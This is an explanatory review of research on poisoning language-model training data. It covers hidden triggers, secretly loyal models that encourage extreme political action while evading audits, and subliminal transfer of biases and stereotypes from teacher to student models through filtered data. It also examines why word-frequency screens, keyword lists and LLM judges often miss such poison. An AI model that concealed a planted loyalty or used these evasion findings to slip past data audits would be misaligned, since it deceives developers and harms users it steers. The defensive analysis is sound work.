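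In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues trained models to misbehave whenever a prompt mentioned Joe Biden. The training prompts called him "President Biden", "POTUS Joe" or "Commander-in-Chief Biden", but never "Joe Biden". They then triggered the behaviour with "Joe Biden". A search of the data for "Joe Biden" would return none of the poisoned prompts, and a search for "Biden" would miss "POTUS Joe". One of the models also misbehaved up to 97% of the time when the prompt named Donald Trump or Barack Obama, neither of whom appeared in the planted phrases. Anyone tracing a bias back to the data should therefore search for similar people or places as well as the one the model names.

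### When nobody suspects the target

Some *ToxScreen* models learned to speak badly of Elon Musk when a conversation was about him, without needing a special trigger word. In the strongest version for each of six models, 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him were negative. Hughes and colleagues call this the stealthiest attack in their collection because it is invisible to "any defender who does not already suspect the target entity".

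The experiment assumes a defender who has the model but not its training data. Someone with the data could see Musk's name in the poisoned prompts, but it would be a weak warning because any large set of instructions contains questions about famous businessmen.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much knowing the target's name helps people who examine a finished model. They trained models to be secretly loyal to one politician, then tried to expose the loyalty with five techniques, such as asking about it directly. Without the politician's name, every technique failed on every model, even when the questioner knew what kind of conversation would set off the behaviour. With the name, success rates ranged from 0% to 17%. Knowing the name therefore helped more than knowing the circumstances, but not enough to expose the loyalty reliably.

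One response is to test many candidate names. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 words and word fragments on each model, one at a time, to see which brought out the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17, but they had put it on the candidate list themselves. The test shows that a defender can often recognise the right word among thousands, but must first think to include it.

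Searching the data for every plausible target doesn't work well either. Suppose a list has 200 well-known people, companies and countries, and each appears in 0.5% of texts. If they appear independently, the list flags 63% of the dataset. Most of the flagged texts do mention a name on the list, so removing bad entries would not help.

Counting each name separately is more useful. A program can count thousands of names in one pass through the data, whereas Lamerton and Roger ran 20 automated conversations with a model for each politician they wanted to check. But if Musk appears in 300 of the developer's 52,000 pairs, the developer can't tell whether that is a lot without something to compare it to.

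### Comparing word frequencies with clean data

A word-frequency screen answers that question by counting the same words in a dataset the developer trusts. It needs no keyword list, because it scores every word. Draganov and colleagues used the same formula in *Insider Training* and *Phantom Transfer*:

ratio(w) = f(w, suspected) / (f(w, reference) + λ/N)

Here f is the fraction of a dataset's words that are w, N is the size of the reference dataset, and λ is 1. The λ/N term prevents division by zero when a word never occurs in the reference. If N counts words, adding this term is the same as adding one to the word's count in the reference.

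In an invented example, a reference dataset has a million words and a suspected dataset has 200,000. The suspected data include ten poisoned answers that each name the same country five times. The table shows the result when that country is Guatemala and when it is Britain.

| Word | Count in reference | Count in suspected data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Guatemala | 4 | 51 (50 planted) | 51 |
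| Britain | 400 | 130 (50 planted) | 1.6 |
| A word new to the reference | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The same 50 planted mentions make Guatemala stand out but hardly affect Britain, because ordinary text already mentions Britain a hundred times as often as Guatemala. The last row is a problem because any unusual surname or misspelling missing from the reference gets a ratio of 5 for appearing once, three times Britain's ratio.

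The developer also needs a threshold. Draganov and colleagues chose theirs using a third dataset, also clean. They calculated the ratios for that dataset, then considered thresholds of 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on, each 10% higher than the last. They picked the lowest at which no more than 5% of the texts contained a word with a ratio above it. They then removed every text in the suspected data that contained a word above that threshold. In the standard version, they used Alpaca as the reference and Dolly, another instruction dataset, to set the threshold.

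With a threshold of 20, the screen in the example would remove all ten answers about Guatemala and any harmless text that mentions the country, but it would keep all ten answers about Britain. Removing those would require a threshold below 1.6, which would also remove every text with a word missing from the reference.

The program splits text only at spaces, so "Guatemala", "Guatemala's" and "Guatemala," count as three different words. This can spread a name's mentions over several entries and make each look less unusual. A developer could fix this by stripping punctuation first.

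The developer could also read the hundred words with the highest ratios instead of deleting anything automatically. In the example, "Guatemala" would be near the top, and the developer could then write a keyword list to find the texts, including "Guatemalan" and the names of the country's cities. Nobody in these experiments tried combining the screen with a keyword list in this way, but it resembles how King and colleagues used a program to suggest search terms.

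### An odd token, Hitler and Israeli dishes

Before testing their own attack, Draganov and colleagues checked that their defences worked on poisoned data other researchers had designed. They compared the frequency screen with an LLM judge.

| Dataset | Poison caught by frequency screen | Clean texts it wrongly flagged | Poison caught by LLM judge | Clean texts it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
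| Clean data only | – | 3.6% | – | 7.8% |
| Inserted token "BadMagick" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Hitler persona | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.07% |
| Israeli dishes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

For the last two datasets, both defences used inside information. The frequency screen compared each dataset with a reference copy that differed only in lacking the poison. The judge received a full description of the attack, including its target and examples of what to look for.

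"BadMagick" is ideal for the frequency screen because it is a nonsense word that ordinary text never contains and the attacker has put it in every poisoned example, so its ratio is very high. The Hitler set consists of facts about Hitler that lead a model to adopt his persona. The researchers made the clean references by removing poison with rules based on features such as "answer tags and dates". The screen may therefore have caught a tag that the poisoned answers shared rather than anything about Hitler.

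Draganov and colleagues do not explain why the screen missed the dishes, but the most likely reason is that it scores each word separately. In the invented example, if 100 poisoned answers all contain the same tag, and the tag never occurs in the reference, its ratio is 500. If the 100 answers instead name 50 different dishes, twice each, every dish has a ratio of only 10, the same as any new word that occurs twice, even though all 100 answers share the theme.

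A judge can recognise that shakshuka and sabich belong to the same cuisine, but this one was also given a description of what to look for. A developer with the same description could have written a keyword list of Israeli dishes, which might also have found most of the set. The researchers didn't try such a list or report how the judge performed on the dishes without the description.

The same caution applies to another of their tests. The researchers gave a judge the codebook for a hidden code, and it perfectly separated 1,035 answers written in that code from 1,035 ordinary ones.

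### Turkeys and the United Kingdom

*Insider Training* shows how the frequency screen performs on a rare target and a common one. Some of its experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a grader scores them, so the training data contained 500 prompts and no answers. The grader rewarded praise of the target, and Draganov and colleagues replaced a quarter or half of the prompts with ones that gave the model a chance to mention it. They also tested a semantic filter, which compares the meaning of whole prompts instead of counting words.

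| Poisoned prompts | Share of the data | Caught by frequency screen | Clean prompts it wrongly flagged | Caught by semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkeys, specially written | 25% | 32% | 1% | 68% |
| UK, specially written | 25% | 11% | 1% | 6% |
| UK, chosen from Alpaca | 50% | 6% | 3% | 11% |

The frequency screen caught turkey prompts at three times the rate of the specially written UK prompts. The formula predicts this, since Alpaca, the reference, mentions the UK 22 times as often as turkeys. In the last row, the screen was only about twice as likely to flag a poisoned prompt as a clean one.

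The breadth of the subject probably matters as well as the frequency of the name. Prompts about turkeys tend to resemble one another, whereas the UK can come up in a question about evensong, shortbread or the Open University. The semantic filter, which doesn't count words, did even worse on the UK. With only two targets, the experiment can't separate the effect of a common name from that of a broad subject.

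Draganov and colleagues did not run a keyword search on these prompts, but they printed five samples of each kind, along with keyword lists for both targets from another experiment. A check by hand shows that the turkey list matches two of the five turkey prompts. The UK list matches three of the five specially written UK prompts but only one of the five from Alpaca. Its misses include a prompt about visiting a stately home at Christmas and a question about the fourth Harry Potter film. Five prompts are too few for a reliable estimate of recall, but even a developer who knew the target would evidently miss many such prompts.

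Missing some poisoned prompts would matter less for discovering the attack than for removing it. If the turkey list matched two-fifths of the 125 poisoned prompts, it would return 50 hits, while an ordinary sample of 500 Alpaca prompts would probably contain none. The developer would know immediately that something was wrong, but deleting the 50 hits would leave 75 poisoned prompts in the data.

Partial removal had mixed results. Deleting what the filters flagged reduced the bias toward turkeys more than deleting a random tenth of the prompts did, but it reduced the bias toward the UK no more than random deletion did.

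### Asking a judge for anything alarming

A developer who doesn't know the target can also ask an LLM judge to look for anything worrying. Lamerton and Roger tried this on the data for their secretly loyal models. The data included three kinds of artificial conversation:

- A user with extreme views wants to take drastic action to help the politician, and the model encourages it.
- A user without such views talks about the same politician, and the model declines to encourage anything extreme.
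- A user with extreme views wants to help a different politician, and the model refuses.

The second and third kinds taught the model to keep its loyalty narrow. The researchers mixed the poisoned data with ordinary chatbot conversations in three proportions. Even at the smallest share of poisoned data, about 3%, the model encouraged extreme action in 56% of test conversations designed to trigger its loyalty.

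They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mix on how concerning each was as training data, from 1 to 5. The instructions did not mention politicians or loyalty.

| Poisoned share | Poisoned conversations to expect in 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 33% |

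The judge gave the top rating to two ordinary conversations in every sample. Precision fell because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find, as the base-rate arithmetic predicts, and there is no sign that the judge got worse. But the counts are so small that five out of seven is compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 36% to 92%. Recall was apparently between a third and a half, but the paper does not give the number of poisoned conversations in each sample or specify whether the refusals count as poisoned.

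Lamerton and Roger suggest that even one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. On these figures, however, 100 conversations from a clean dataset would also produce about two top ratings, so someone has to read the flagged conversations to find out whether there is anything to investigate.

The judge's task was also easy in one respect, because a conversation that encourages political violence is alarming whichever politician it is meant to help. A slanted answer about Joe Biden's health care plan would probably get a low rating, so these results provide little evidence about milder forms of targeted bias.

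There was no keyword search for comparison, but an invented dataset of 10,000 conversations shows roughly how one would do. Suppose 300 conversations encourage extreme action for the politician, 300 are harmless ones about him, 300 are refusals about other politicians, and 50 of the remaining 9,100 mention him in passing. If every harmful conversation names him, a search for his name returns 650 conversations, including all 300 harmful ones. Its precision is only 46% because the harmless conversations contain his name too.

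If the judge gave 40% of the harmful conversations and 2% of the others a score of 5, it would flag 314 conversations, including 120 of the 300 harmful ones. The name search therefore finds two and a half times as many harmful conversations but requires about twice as much reading.

The two methods work better together. A reader can learn which politician to search for from one harmful conversation, so the judge does not need to find most of the poison. In the 3% mix, the reader would have had to read three conversations.

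A rarer attack would take more work to find. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is poisoned, as in the smallest Biden experiment, and the judge still gives 40% of the poisoned conversations the top rating. The judge would have to rate about 7,500 conversations to give the developer a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. The developer would also have to read about 150 false alarms, which would take two and a half hours at a minute each. The developer could then search the whole dataset for the politician's name and find the other poisoned conversations that contain it.

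## Experiments in which the name was removed and the bias remained

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) added 50 examples that never mentioned James Bond to the training data of a program that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The program then labelled 49% of negative sentences about a James Bond film as positive. In more recent experiments, researchers have a language model with some existing preference (the teacher) write training data. They delete every text that mentions the object of the preference and train a second model (the student) on the rest. The student often acquires the teacher's preference anyway.

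### Numbers from a model that prefers owls

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. In their main experiment, the teacher had a strong preference for owls and wrote only sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". A filter discarded any answer that broke a strict format, so no words got through. The student started from the same base model as the teacher. After training on the numbers, it named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before.

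The researchers compared this student with the original model, which had no extra training, and with a model trained on numbers that the original model wrote when it had no special preference. Both named owls less often than the student did, so training on number sequences alone can't explain the change. The experiment also worked with other animals and with trees. The change can also affect a student's tone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes students of teachers with a preference for cats giving answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", but reports that students only "sometimes" acquire the trait.

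Harmful tendencies passed to students in the same way as a love of owls. When a teacher model tended to give harmful answers, its students gave harmful answers too, even after the researchers had used a keyword list to remove numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Harmful tendencies also passed through written solutions to maths problems, although the researchers had kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless.

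Cloud and colleagues then checked whether their filters had simply missed something, and looked for signs of the trait in three ways:

- They asked language models to classify the data. The models could not reliably detect the trait.
- They put examples from the data into a model's prompt instead of training on them, to see whether the model would pick up the trait from reading. It did not do so reliably.
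- They read many of the examples themselves and found nothing.

A keyword list for owls would also have correctly found nothing, because the data contain no references to owls. The list's recall is undefined here, since calculating it would mean dividing by zero references.

Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, changed the preferences of a student based on the same model but not those of a student based on Qwen2.5, an unrelated model from the Chinese company Alibaba. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the models' starting weights, training text, size and architecture, and found that teacher and student do not have to share any of them for the effect to occur. A developer therefore cannot rely on avoiding the problem by never training a model on data from a close relative.

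### How many references one keyword catches

In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) used creative writing, computer code and maths solutions instead of lists of numbers, which few suppliers sell. Each teacher model had one stereotype: that men make better leaders, that Black people are more athletic than intelligent, that Muslims are dangerous, or that poor people are lazy. The researchers tested whether a student model would learn the stereotype from texts that never referred to the group.

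Cho and colleagues removed references to the group in two steps. A keyword filter deleted every text containing the group's name as a whole word, regardless of capitalization. An LLM judge then read the remaining texts and deleted any that referred to the group indirectly. They published the number of texts deleted at each step, so readers can estimate how many references the keyword filter missed.

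For each stereotype, the teacher based on Meta's Llama model wrote 6,653 pieces of creative writing. For men, the keyword filter removed 168 and the judge removed another 896. If the judge was right, 1,064 texts referred to men and the keyword filter caught 16% of them. The table gives the same calculation for the other stereotypes and for two more teachers, based on Mistral and OLMo, which also wrote 6,653 texts per stereotype.

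| Group | Llama teacher | Mistral teacher | OLMo teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 168 of 1,064 (16%) | 1,060 of 3,414 (31%) | 580 of 2,239 (26%) |
| Black people | 381 of 642 (59%) | 1,108 of 1,592 (70%) | 1,252 of 1,718 (73%) |
| Muslims | 247 of 847 (29%) | 1,693 of 3,304 (51%) | 1,110 of 2,701 (41%) |
| Poor people | 110 of 686 (16%) | 962 of 2,433 (40%) | 399 of 1,474 (27%) |

Across all 12 datasets, the keyword caught 41%. The figures for the other kinds of text vary even more, from 15% to 81% for code and from 0% to 99% for maths.

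These percentages depend on a very broad definition of a reference. Cho and colleagues told the judge to count subtle and indirect allusions, as well as refusals and disclaimers, in which the teacher declines to write something or adds a warning. Refusals can't explain the low figure for men, because the Llama teacher refused only about 0.1% of the time on that subject, or roughly seven texts. On race it refused 1% of the time, so refusals could account for up to a quarter of the judge's 261 deletions.

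Allusions are harder to assess. A judge looking for subtle references to men could reasonably flag a story about a wise king, or any story with a hero called Jack. The paper reports no human check of the judge's decisions. If only half of the judge's 896 deletions were real references, the keyword caught 27% instead of 16%. Any references the judge missed would lower that figure.

The percentages for race look too high. They were the highest for every teacher and every kind of text, most likely because "black" is also a colour. Cho and colleagues do not print the race keyword, but in one set of maths solutions it removed 291 texts and the judge found only four more. Maths problems often involve objects such as black marbles and seldom discuss Black people. If half of the Llama teacher's 381 keyword matches referred to the colour, the keyword caught 42% of the real references instead of 59%.

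This test also used little more than a bare name. A list that included "mosque" and "Ramadan" would surely have caught more than "Muslim" did. The developer who searched for "United Kingdom", "Britain" and "British" relied on names in much the same way.

### What the students learned from the remaining stories

After both filters, Cho and colleagues had 3,239 to 3,700 stories and other pieces for each student. One surviving text from the teacher whose bias was that Muslims are dangerous is an outline for a zombie thriller set in an abandoned prison. Another is a love story about a boy who can summon fire and a girl who can conjure ice.

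To measure what the students had learned, the researchers used BBQ, a published set of questions about social stereotypes. Each question describes a situation and asks, for example, which of two people probably committed a crime, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is always "unknown". The score is

bias score = 100 × (S − A) / (S + A) × (1 − accuracy)

where S is the number of answers that fit the stereotype, A is the number that go against it, and accuracy is the share of "unknown" answers. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 40 questions out of 100, gives the stereotyped answer to 45 and the opposite answer to 15. Its score is 100 × 30/60 × 0.6, or 30. That is simply the stereotyped answers minus the opposite ones, as a percentage of all the questions.

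The table shows how much each student's score rose during training. Each student learned from a teacher based on the same model as the student.

| Stereotype | Llama | Mistral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims are dangerous | +46.3 | +35.4 | +26.8 |
| Poor people are lazy | +21.9 | +7.6 | +7.7 |
| Black people are athletic | +16.6 | +14.5 | +8.9 |
| Men are better leaders | +16.0 | +20.6 | +22.3 |

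These are each student's highest results during training, which overstates the increases a little, but all 12 scores were also up at the other point in training that the researchers reported. Some of the smaller changes could be partly due to chance. Every published score for Muslims is a multiple of 1/82, so that test apparently has only 82 questions, and a change of five percentage points would be about four answers.

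The control experiments show that the stereotype came from the teacher. At the third pass through the data, the Llama students' scores had risen by an average of 21.6 points across the four stereotypes. Stories by an ordinary Llama model with no stereotype raised the average by only 0.9 points, and stories from the biased teacher's model but without the stereotype raised it by 4.7. The change was also specific to the target group. At the same stage, the Llama student's score for Muslims had risen by 31.7 points, while its average score for other religions had fallen by three.

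Students also repeated the stereotypes in free-form answers. GPT-4o classified 18.8% of the original Llama's answers to questions about poverty as biased, compared with about 80% of the student's. For race, the share rose from 20% to 70%. Asked why some people remain poor all their lives, one student answered that they make bad decisions and lack discipline.

Other kinds of text had weaker effects. Code raised the scores by 7.9 points on average. Maths solutions had no meaningful effect, with no score rising by more than 2.5 points. Cloud and colleagues, however, had passed on harmful tendencies through maths. Stories written by another model usually had weaker effects too. The Llama teacher's stories still raised Mistral's score for Muslims by 23 points, but lowered OLMo's score for men by 15.

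Cho and colleagues also ran two safety classifiers, which developers use to catch harmful content, on 14,800 of the filtered texts. One flagged 77 texts and the other flagged 422. They checked the texts flagged for hate or unethical content and found none that expressed the stereotype in question. One of the texts they checked was a reply to a request for a short nature poem, and it recommended Hitler's landscape paintings as inspiration.

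### Long keyword lists and a judge that knew the target

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues used a stricter defence than one keyword and a judge. They first applied the long keyword lists described earlier. They then told an LLM judge the target and the method, and had it rate every remaining answer three times for any sign of favour toward the target. They discarded an answer if any of its ratings was above zero.

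The surviving answers are short and dull. A pro-British teacher defined an API, a way for programs to communicate, as "A software intermediary" and correctly converted 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

The researchers trained four models on such data and asked each model roughly 50 versions of a question like "What is your favourite country?" The **target-mention rate** is the share of answers that name the target. The table gives the rates for students of a teacher based on Google's Gemma 3.

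| Student | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 84% | 16% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 | 62% | 92% | 18% | 34% |
| OLMo 2 | 42% | 74% | 2% | 10% |

As a control, the researchers trained the same four models on answers that the same teacher wrote without any preference. Those students named the targets 0.25% of the time on average, compared with 51% in the table, and none exceeded 2%. The preference in the table therefore came from the teacher's preference, not from training on short answers. It also passed between unrelated models, which had not happened with the number sequences.

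The bias did not always pass from teacher to student. OLMo 2 named Stalin in only 2% of its answers, and data from a GPT-4.1 teacher that was supposed to admire Stalin had almost no effect on any student. Another test used 30 famous people as targets. Among students based on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the rate of naming the target rose by 20 points or more for six of them, including Einstein and Nelson Mandela. For 12 others, including Picasso and Angela Merkel, it did not rise at all. This test was harder because the questions asked about people in general, so a student could have become fonder of Picasso and still have named Einstein.

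Draganov and colleagues then screened the filtered data again. Their word-frequency screens flagged 4.1% to 5.4% of the answers. The ordinary version of the screen had flagged 3.6% of clean data, so it barely distinguished biased data from clean data. Many of the flagged answers just contained computer code. A judge with no information about the attack flagged at most 1.2% of the biased data, although it had flagged 7.8% of clean data. A judge with a full description of the attack and the target flagged 1.4% to 5.8%.

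That last result is weaker evidence about judges than it may appear, because a very similar judge had already removed everything it found suspicious and the second judge saw only the answers that remained. A more useful test is whether removing the newly flagged answers affected the students. The table gives target-mention rates averaged over the four students and four targets.

| Treatment of the data | Average rate |
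|---|---|
| No further screening | 51% |
| Delete a random tenth | 56% |
| Word-frequency screen, ordinary reference | 52% |
| Word-frequency screen, clean copy as reference | 53% |
| Judge without information | 53% |
| Judge with full information | 48% |
| Have another model paraphrase every answer | 36% |
| Train on the same teacher's clean answers instead | 0.25% |

Deleting answers at random cannot have strengthened the bias, so the rise from 51% to 56% is presumably noise. The fall to 48% is no larger, so it could be noise too. Only paraphrasing seems to have weakened the bias on average, and most of the bias remained even after 52,000 answers were rewritten.

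### Mixing in clean data

In all these datasets, the biased teacher wrote every answer. The same might be true of our developer's data if one supplier provides all 52,000 pairs, but many developers combine data from several sources.

Draganov and colleagues tested the effect of dilution by training Gemma 3 on mixtures of clean answers and answers by a pro-Catholic teacher. The bias depended on the share of biased answers, not their number. A dataset with 2,000 biased answers out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000.

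This differs from the backdoor research mentioned earlier, in which the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. It also differs from the openly slanted answers about Joe Biden, which biased a model when they were one in a thousand training examples. If the pattern holds for other targets, a few dozen of these subtle answers would have little effect in a large dataset, and attackers would have to supply a substantial part of the data.

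Dilution is therefore a real defence, but it can take a lot of data. To reduce the supplier's 52,000 pairs to 40% of the total, the developer would need 78,000 other pairs and would have to be sure they were clean. Buying from a second supplier does not help if its model has the same bias. When Draganov and colleagues mixed answers from two different teachers in equal parts, the UK still appeared in 44% of the student's answers and Reagan in 22%, while neither appeared in the control's answers.

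### Answers that name a close relative of the target

The target-mention rate is also a keyword search, run on the student's answers instead of the training data, so it too misses bias that doesn't name the target. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier post about this work, reports that some students of a pro-Catholic teacher came to prefer Eastern Orthodoxy, and that students of the pro-Stalin teacher often preferred Lenin. A search for "Catholic" or "Stalin" counts those answers as unbiased.

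Draganov and colleagues later added a wider count, which also includes answers containing "Christian" or "Orthodox" for Catholicism and answers naming Lenin, Putin or Khrushchev for Stalin.

| Student | Intended target | Names the target | Names the target or a relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Catholicism | 42% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 | Catholicism | 62% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 16% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 | Stalin | 18% | 45% |

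After training on the pro-Catholic data, OLMo 2 nearly always chose some form of Christianity, according to the wider count. After training on the same teacher's clean data, it did so in none of its answers. By the narrow count, the pro-Catholic data seems to have had fairly little influence.

A wider list also brings back false matches. The program searches for the extra words as substrings, so "Orthodox" matches "Orthodox Judaism" and "Putin" matches "computing". Such matches must be rare in answers about a favourite leader, but a developer who reused the list on longer texts would soon get them.

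The two counts also show roughly how unreliable any single figure is. The wider count includes everything in the narrow one, so it should never be lower, but in several cases it is. After paraphrasing, for example, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 60% of answers by the narrow count, but Reagan or another listed president in only 44% by the wider one. The researchers must have scored two separate sets of answers, and the rates evidently varied by at least 16 points between them. The averages over 16 students are much steadier.

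Asking a model only for its favourite leader can also miss a change, because the model may merely have stopped disliking the target. After training on the pro-Stalin data, GPT-4.1 named Stalin as its favourite leader in only 16% of answers. When asked for its least favourite, it never named him, while the version trained on clean data did so 36% of the time.

### Whether the remaining texts held clues

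Readers of the earlier post objected that the filtered data still contained hints. For example, the phrase "forging ahead" kept recurring in the pro-Stalin data. On this view, the students learned from associations that a careful enough reader could have found, which would make the effect less mysterious than students picking up a love of owls from numbers.

Some of the answers that the informed judge removed support the objection. When asked for two examples of a liquid, the pro-British teacher gave tea and rain. For an equation relating two variables, it wrote y = mx + c, which is the usual form in British schools, while American schools use y = mx + b. The pro-Catholic teacher completed a rhyme for "fire" and "spire" with "choir". A British reader might recognise the equation, but no keyword list would include the letter c.

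The students trained after the informed judge's deletions still named the targets 48% of the time, which suggests that a few revealing answers like these did not carry the whole bias. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the researchers' follow-up post from February 2026, also tested the idea that the overt examples were responsible and concluded that it "seems to be incorrect". In another experiment, the researchers adjusted a teacher's internal activity as it wrote, so that its data expressed the preference openly, and left that data unfiltered. Students trained on it named the target or a relative at most 26% of the time. Open praise was evidently not what made the filtered data effective, although the two kinds of data also differed in other ways.

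The clues could instead be faint and spread over thousands of answers, and the Hitler dataset from the earlier tests shows that this can happen. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* quotes the dataset's creators, who describe it as 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, each harmless and none unique to him. A judge who reads one answer at a time sees only a harmless fact about somebody, but the trained model combined the facts.

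Draganov and colleagues trained a small model on 12,000 examples each from the clean data and the four biased datasets in *Phantom Transfer*, then had it guess which dataset new answers came from. It was right 40% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance, so the answers contained some faint clues to their source. Deleting every answer that the classifier did not classify as clean eliminated the preference for Stalin in GPT-4.1 mini, but the rates for the other three targets remained between 34% and 56%. The deletions left much smaller datasets, which could explain part of the improvement. A developer would also seldom have thousands of known examples of the attack to train a classifier on.

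One commenter on the earlier post gave Claude Opus 4.5, a strong Anthropic model, the first 1,000 examples from each of five datasets, without the most overt ones. The commenter also gave it the post, which explained the method, with the target's name blanked out. The model identified Stalin, the United Kingdom and New York City, but missed Catholicism and Reagan.

This is far better than the judges that read one answer at a time did. But the commenter made only one attempt per dataset in each of two settings. The model also guessed countries and famous cities very often, so two of its three successes may have been partly luck.

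The researchers had earlier run a similar test without explaining the method. They told Claude only that the data were supposed to make a model concise and might be poisoned. Claude identified just one of the three targets it found in the commenter's test, Stalin, and described that dataset as pro-Russian and hostile to Western values. It described the New York data as an attempt to make a model invent facts, and the British data as an attempt to make it worse at design tasks. A developer who suspects a supplier but has no description of the attack would have to use a prompt like this one.

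## Why a bias can persist without the name

Researchers have two main explanations for how a student can acquire a bias from text that never names the target. The **shared-association** explanation is that the text contains weak links to the target, such as a theme, a tone or a choice of example, and that many language models have learned the same links. For example, a model biased toward Britain might suggest tea slightly more often than coffee. The **shared-weights** explanation is that the text contains statistical quirks of the model that wrote it, and that these quirks affect only a student that started from the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

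The explanations predict different results.

| Test | Shared associations | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Train a student from another model family | It acquires the bias | It does not |
| Have an unbiased model paraphrase the text first | Much of the bias remains | The bias disappears |
| Read thousands of examples together | A good reader may find clues | A reader finds nothing |

The results with number sequences fit the shared-weights explanation. Cloud and colleagues found that animal preferences passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights, but not from GPT-4.1 nano to the unrelated Qwen2.5. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal, even though the answer still contains the same numbers.

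The answers in *Phantom Transfer* fit the shared-association explanation better. The bias passed between unrelated models, and most of it survived paraphrasing.

The stories that Cho and colleagues used may transmit bias through both shared associations and shared weights. Averaged over four stereotypes, stories from a Mistral teacher raised a Mistral student's bias score by 19.3 points, while stories from a Llama teacher raised it by 6.6. For an OLMo student, stories from an OLMo teacher raised the score by 13.5 points and stories from a Llama teacher lowered it by 2.7. Shared associations alone would not explain why the Llama stories worked less well than the others, and shared weights alone would not explain why they worked on Mistral at all.

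The paraphrasing test is informative only if the paraphrasing model is unbiased. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) told a Llama model to love tigers and had it paraphrase Alpaca's data without changing the meaning. They filtered out references to tigers, but a student trained on the paraphrases still acquired the preference. A developer who paraphrases a supplier's data to clean it could therefore add a new bias.

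### A small step toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that supports the shared-weights explanation. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's. The student takes one step of gradient descent, adjusting each weight slightly to make its outputs more like the teacher's. If the step is small enough, it moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

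Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the central argument. Call the change in the teacher's weights Δ, and let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs have moved by about JΔ. The student's first step toward matching them is proportional to JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. To check whether this step points toward the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

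Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student copies.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. Its bias toward owls equals a, and its output equals a + b. The teacher and the student both start with a and b at zero. Training raises the teacher's a to 1, so its output also rises from 0 to 1. The student is then trained only on the teacher's output. Because both weights affect the output equally, gradient descent raises each of the student's weights to 0.5, which gives it half the teacher's bias toward owls.

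Now suppose another student outputs b − a instead. It learns to output 1 by raising b to 0.5 and lowering a to −0.5, so the same data make it dislike owls. In a real network, the effect of each weight depends on all the others, and two models with different starting weights differ in roughly this way.

The theorem covers only one small step, while real training takes thousands, and it does not predict how much of a particular trait the student will acquire. It also concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas the teacher in the main owl experiment had only received a prompt, so its weights were the same as the student's. Finally, the theorem shows only that shared weights are sufficient for a step toward the teacher, which is consistent with the finding, mentioned earlier, that teacher and student need not share them.

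Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many training steps. They used a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started with the same weights as the teacher had before training, saw only images of random noise, and learned to copy the teacher's spare outputs. Over 100 runs, the student recognised an average of 55% of handwritten digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

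The student learned to read digits over about 300 training steps, each of which helped only very slightly. The direction that best copied the spare outputs was almost at right angles to the direction that best improved digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but it was slightly helpful on 78% of the steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small helpful part from each step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the spare outputs as well as before.

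Shared starting weights don't guarantee that a trait will pass from teacher to student, though. Zhang and Chen trained networks to recognise both digits and clothes, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The students started from the weights the teacher had before this change and copied only the teacher's digit outputs. A narrow, simple network acquired about 41% of the teacher's confusion. Convolutional networks, a type designed for images, acquired almost none, because the teacher's mistake about clothes had hardly affected its digit outputs.

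### Which tokens carry the signal

Researchers have proposed two explanations of where the signal lies in the number sequences. The first is **token entanglement**, which Zur and colleagues suggested in 2025, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and is more likely to write tokens with high scores. It computes all the scores from a much smaller set of internal numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently. Raising the score of "owl" therefore raises the scores of some unrelated tokens, perhaps "087". A teacher biased toward owls would write "087" slightly too often, and a student that learned to do the same would become more likely to say "owl".

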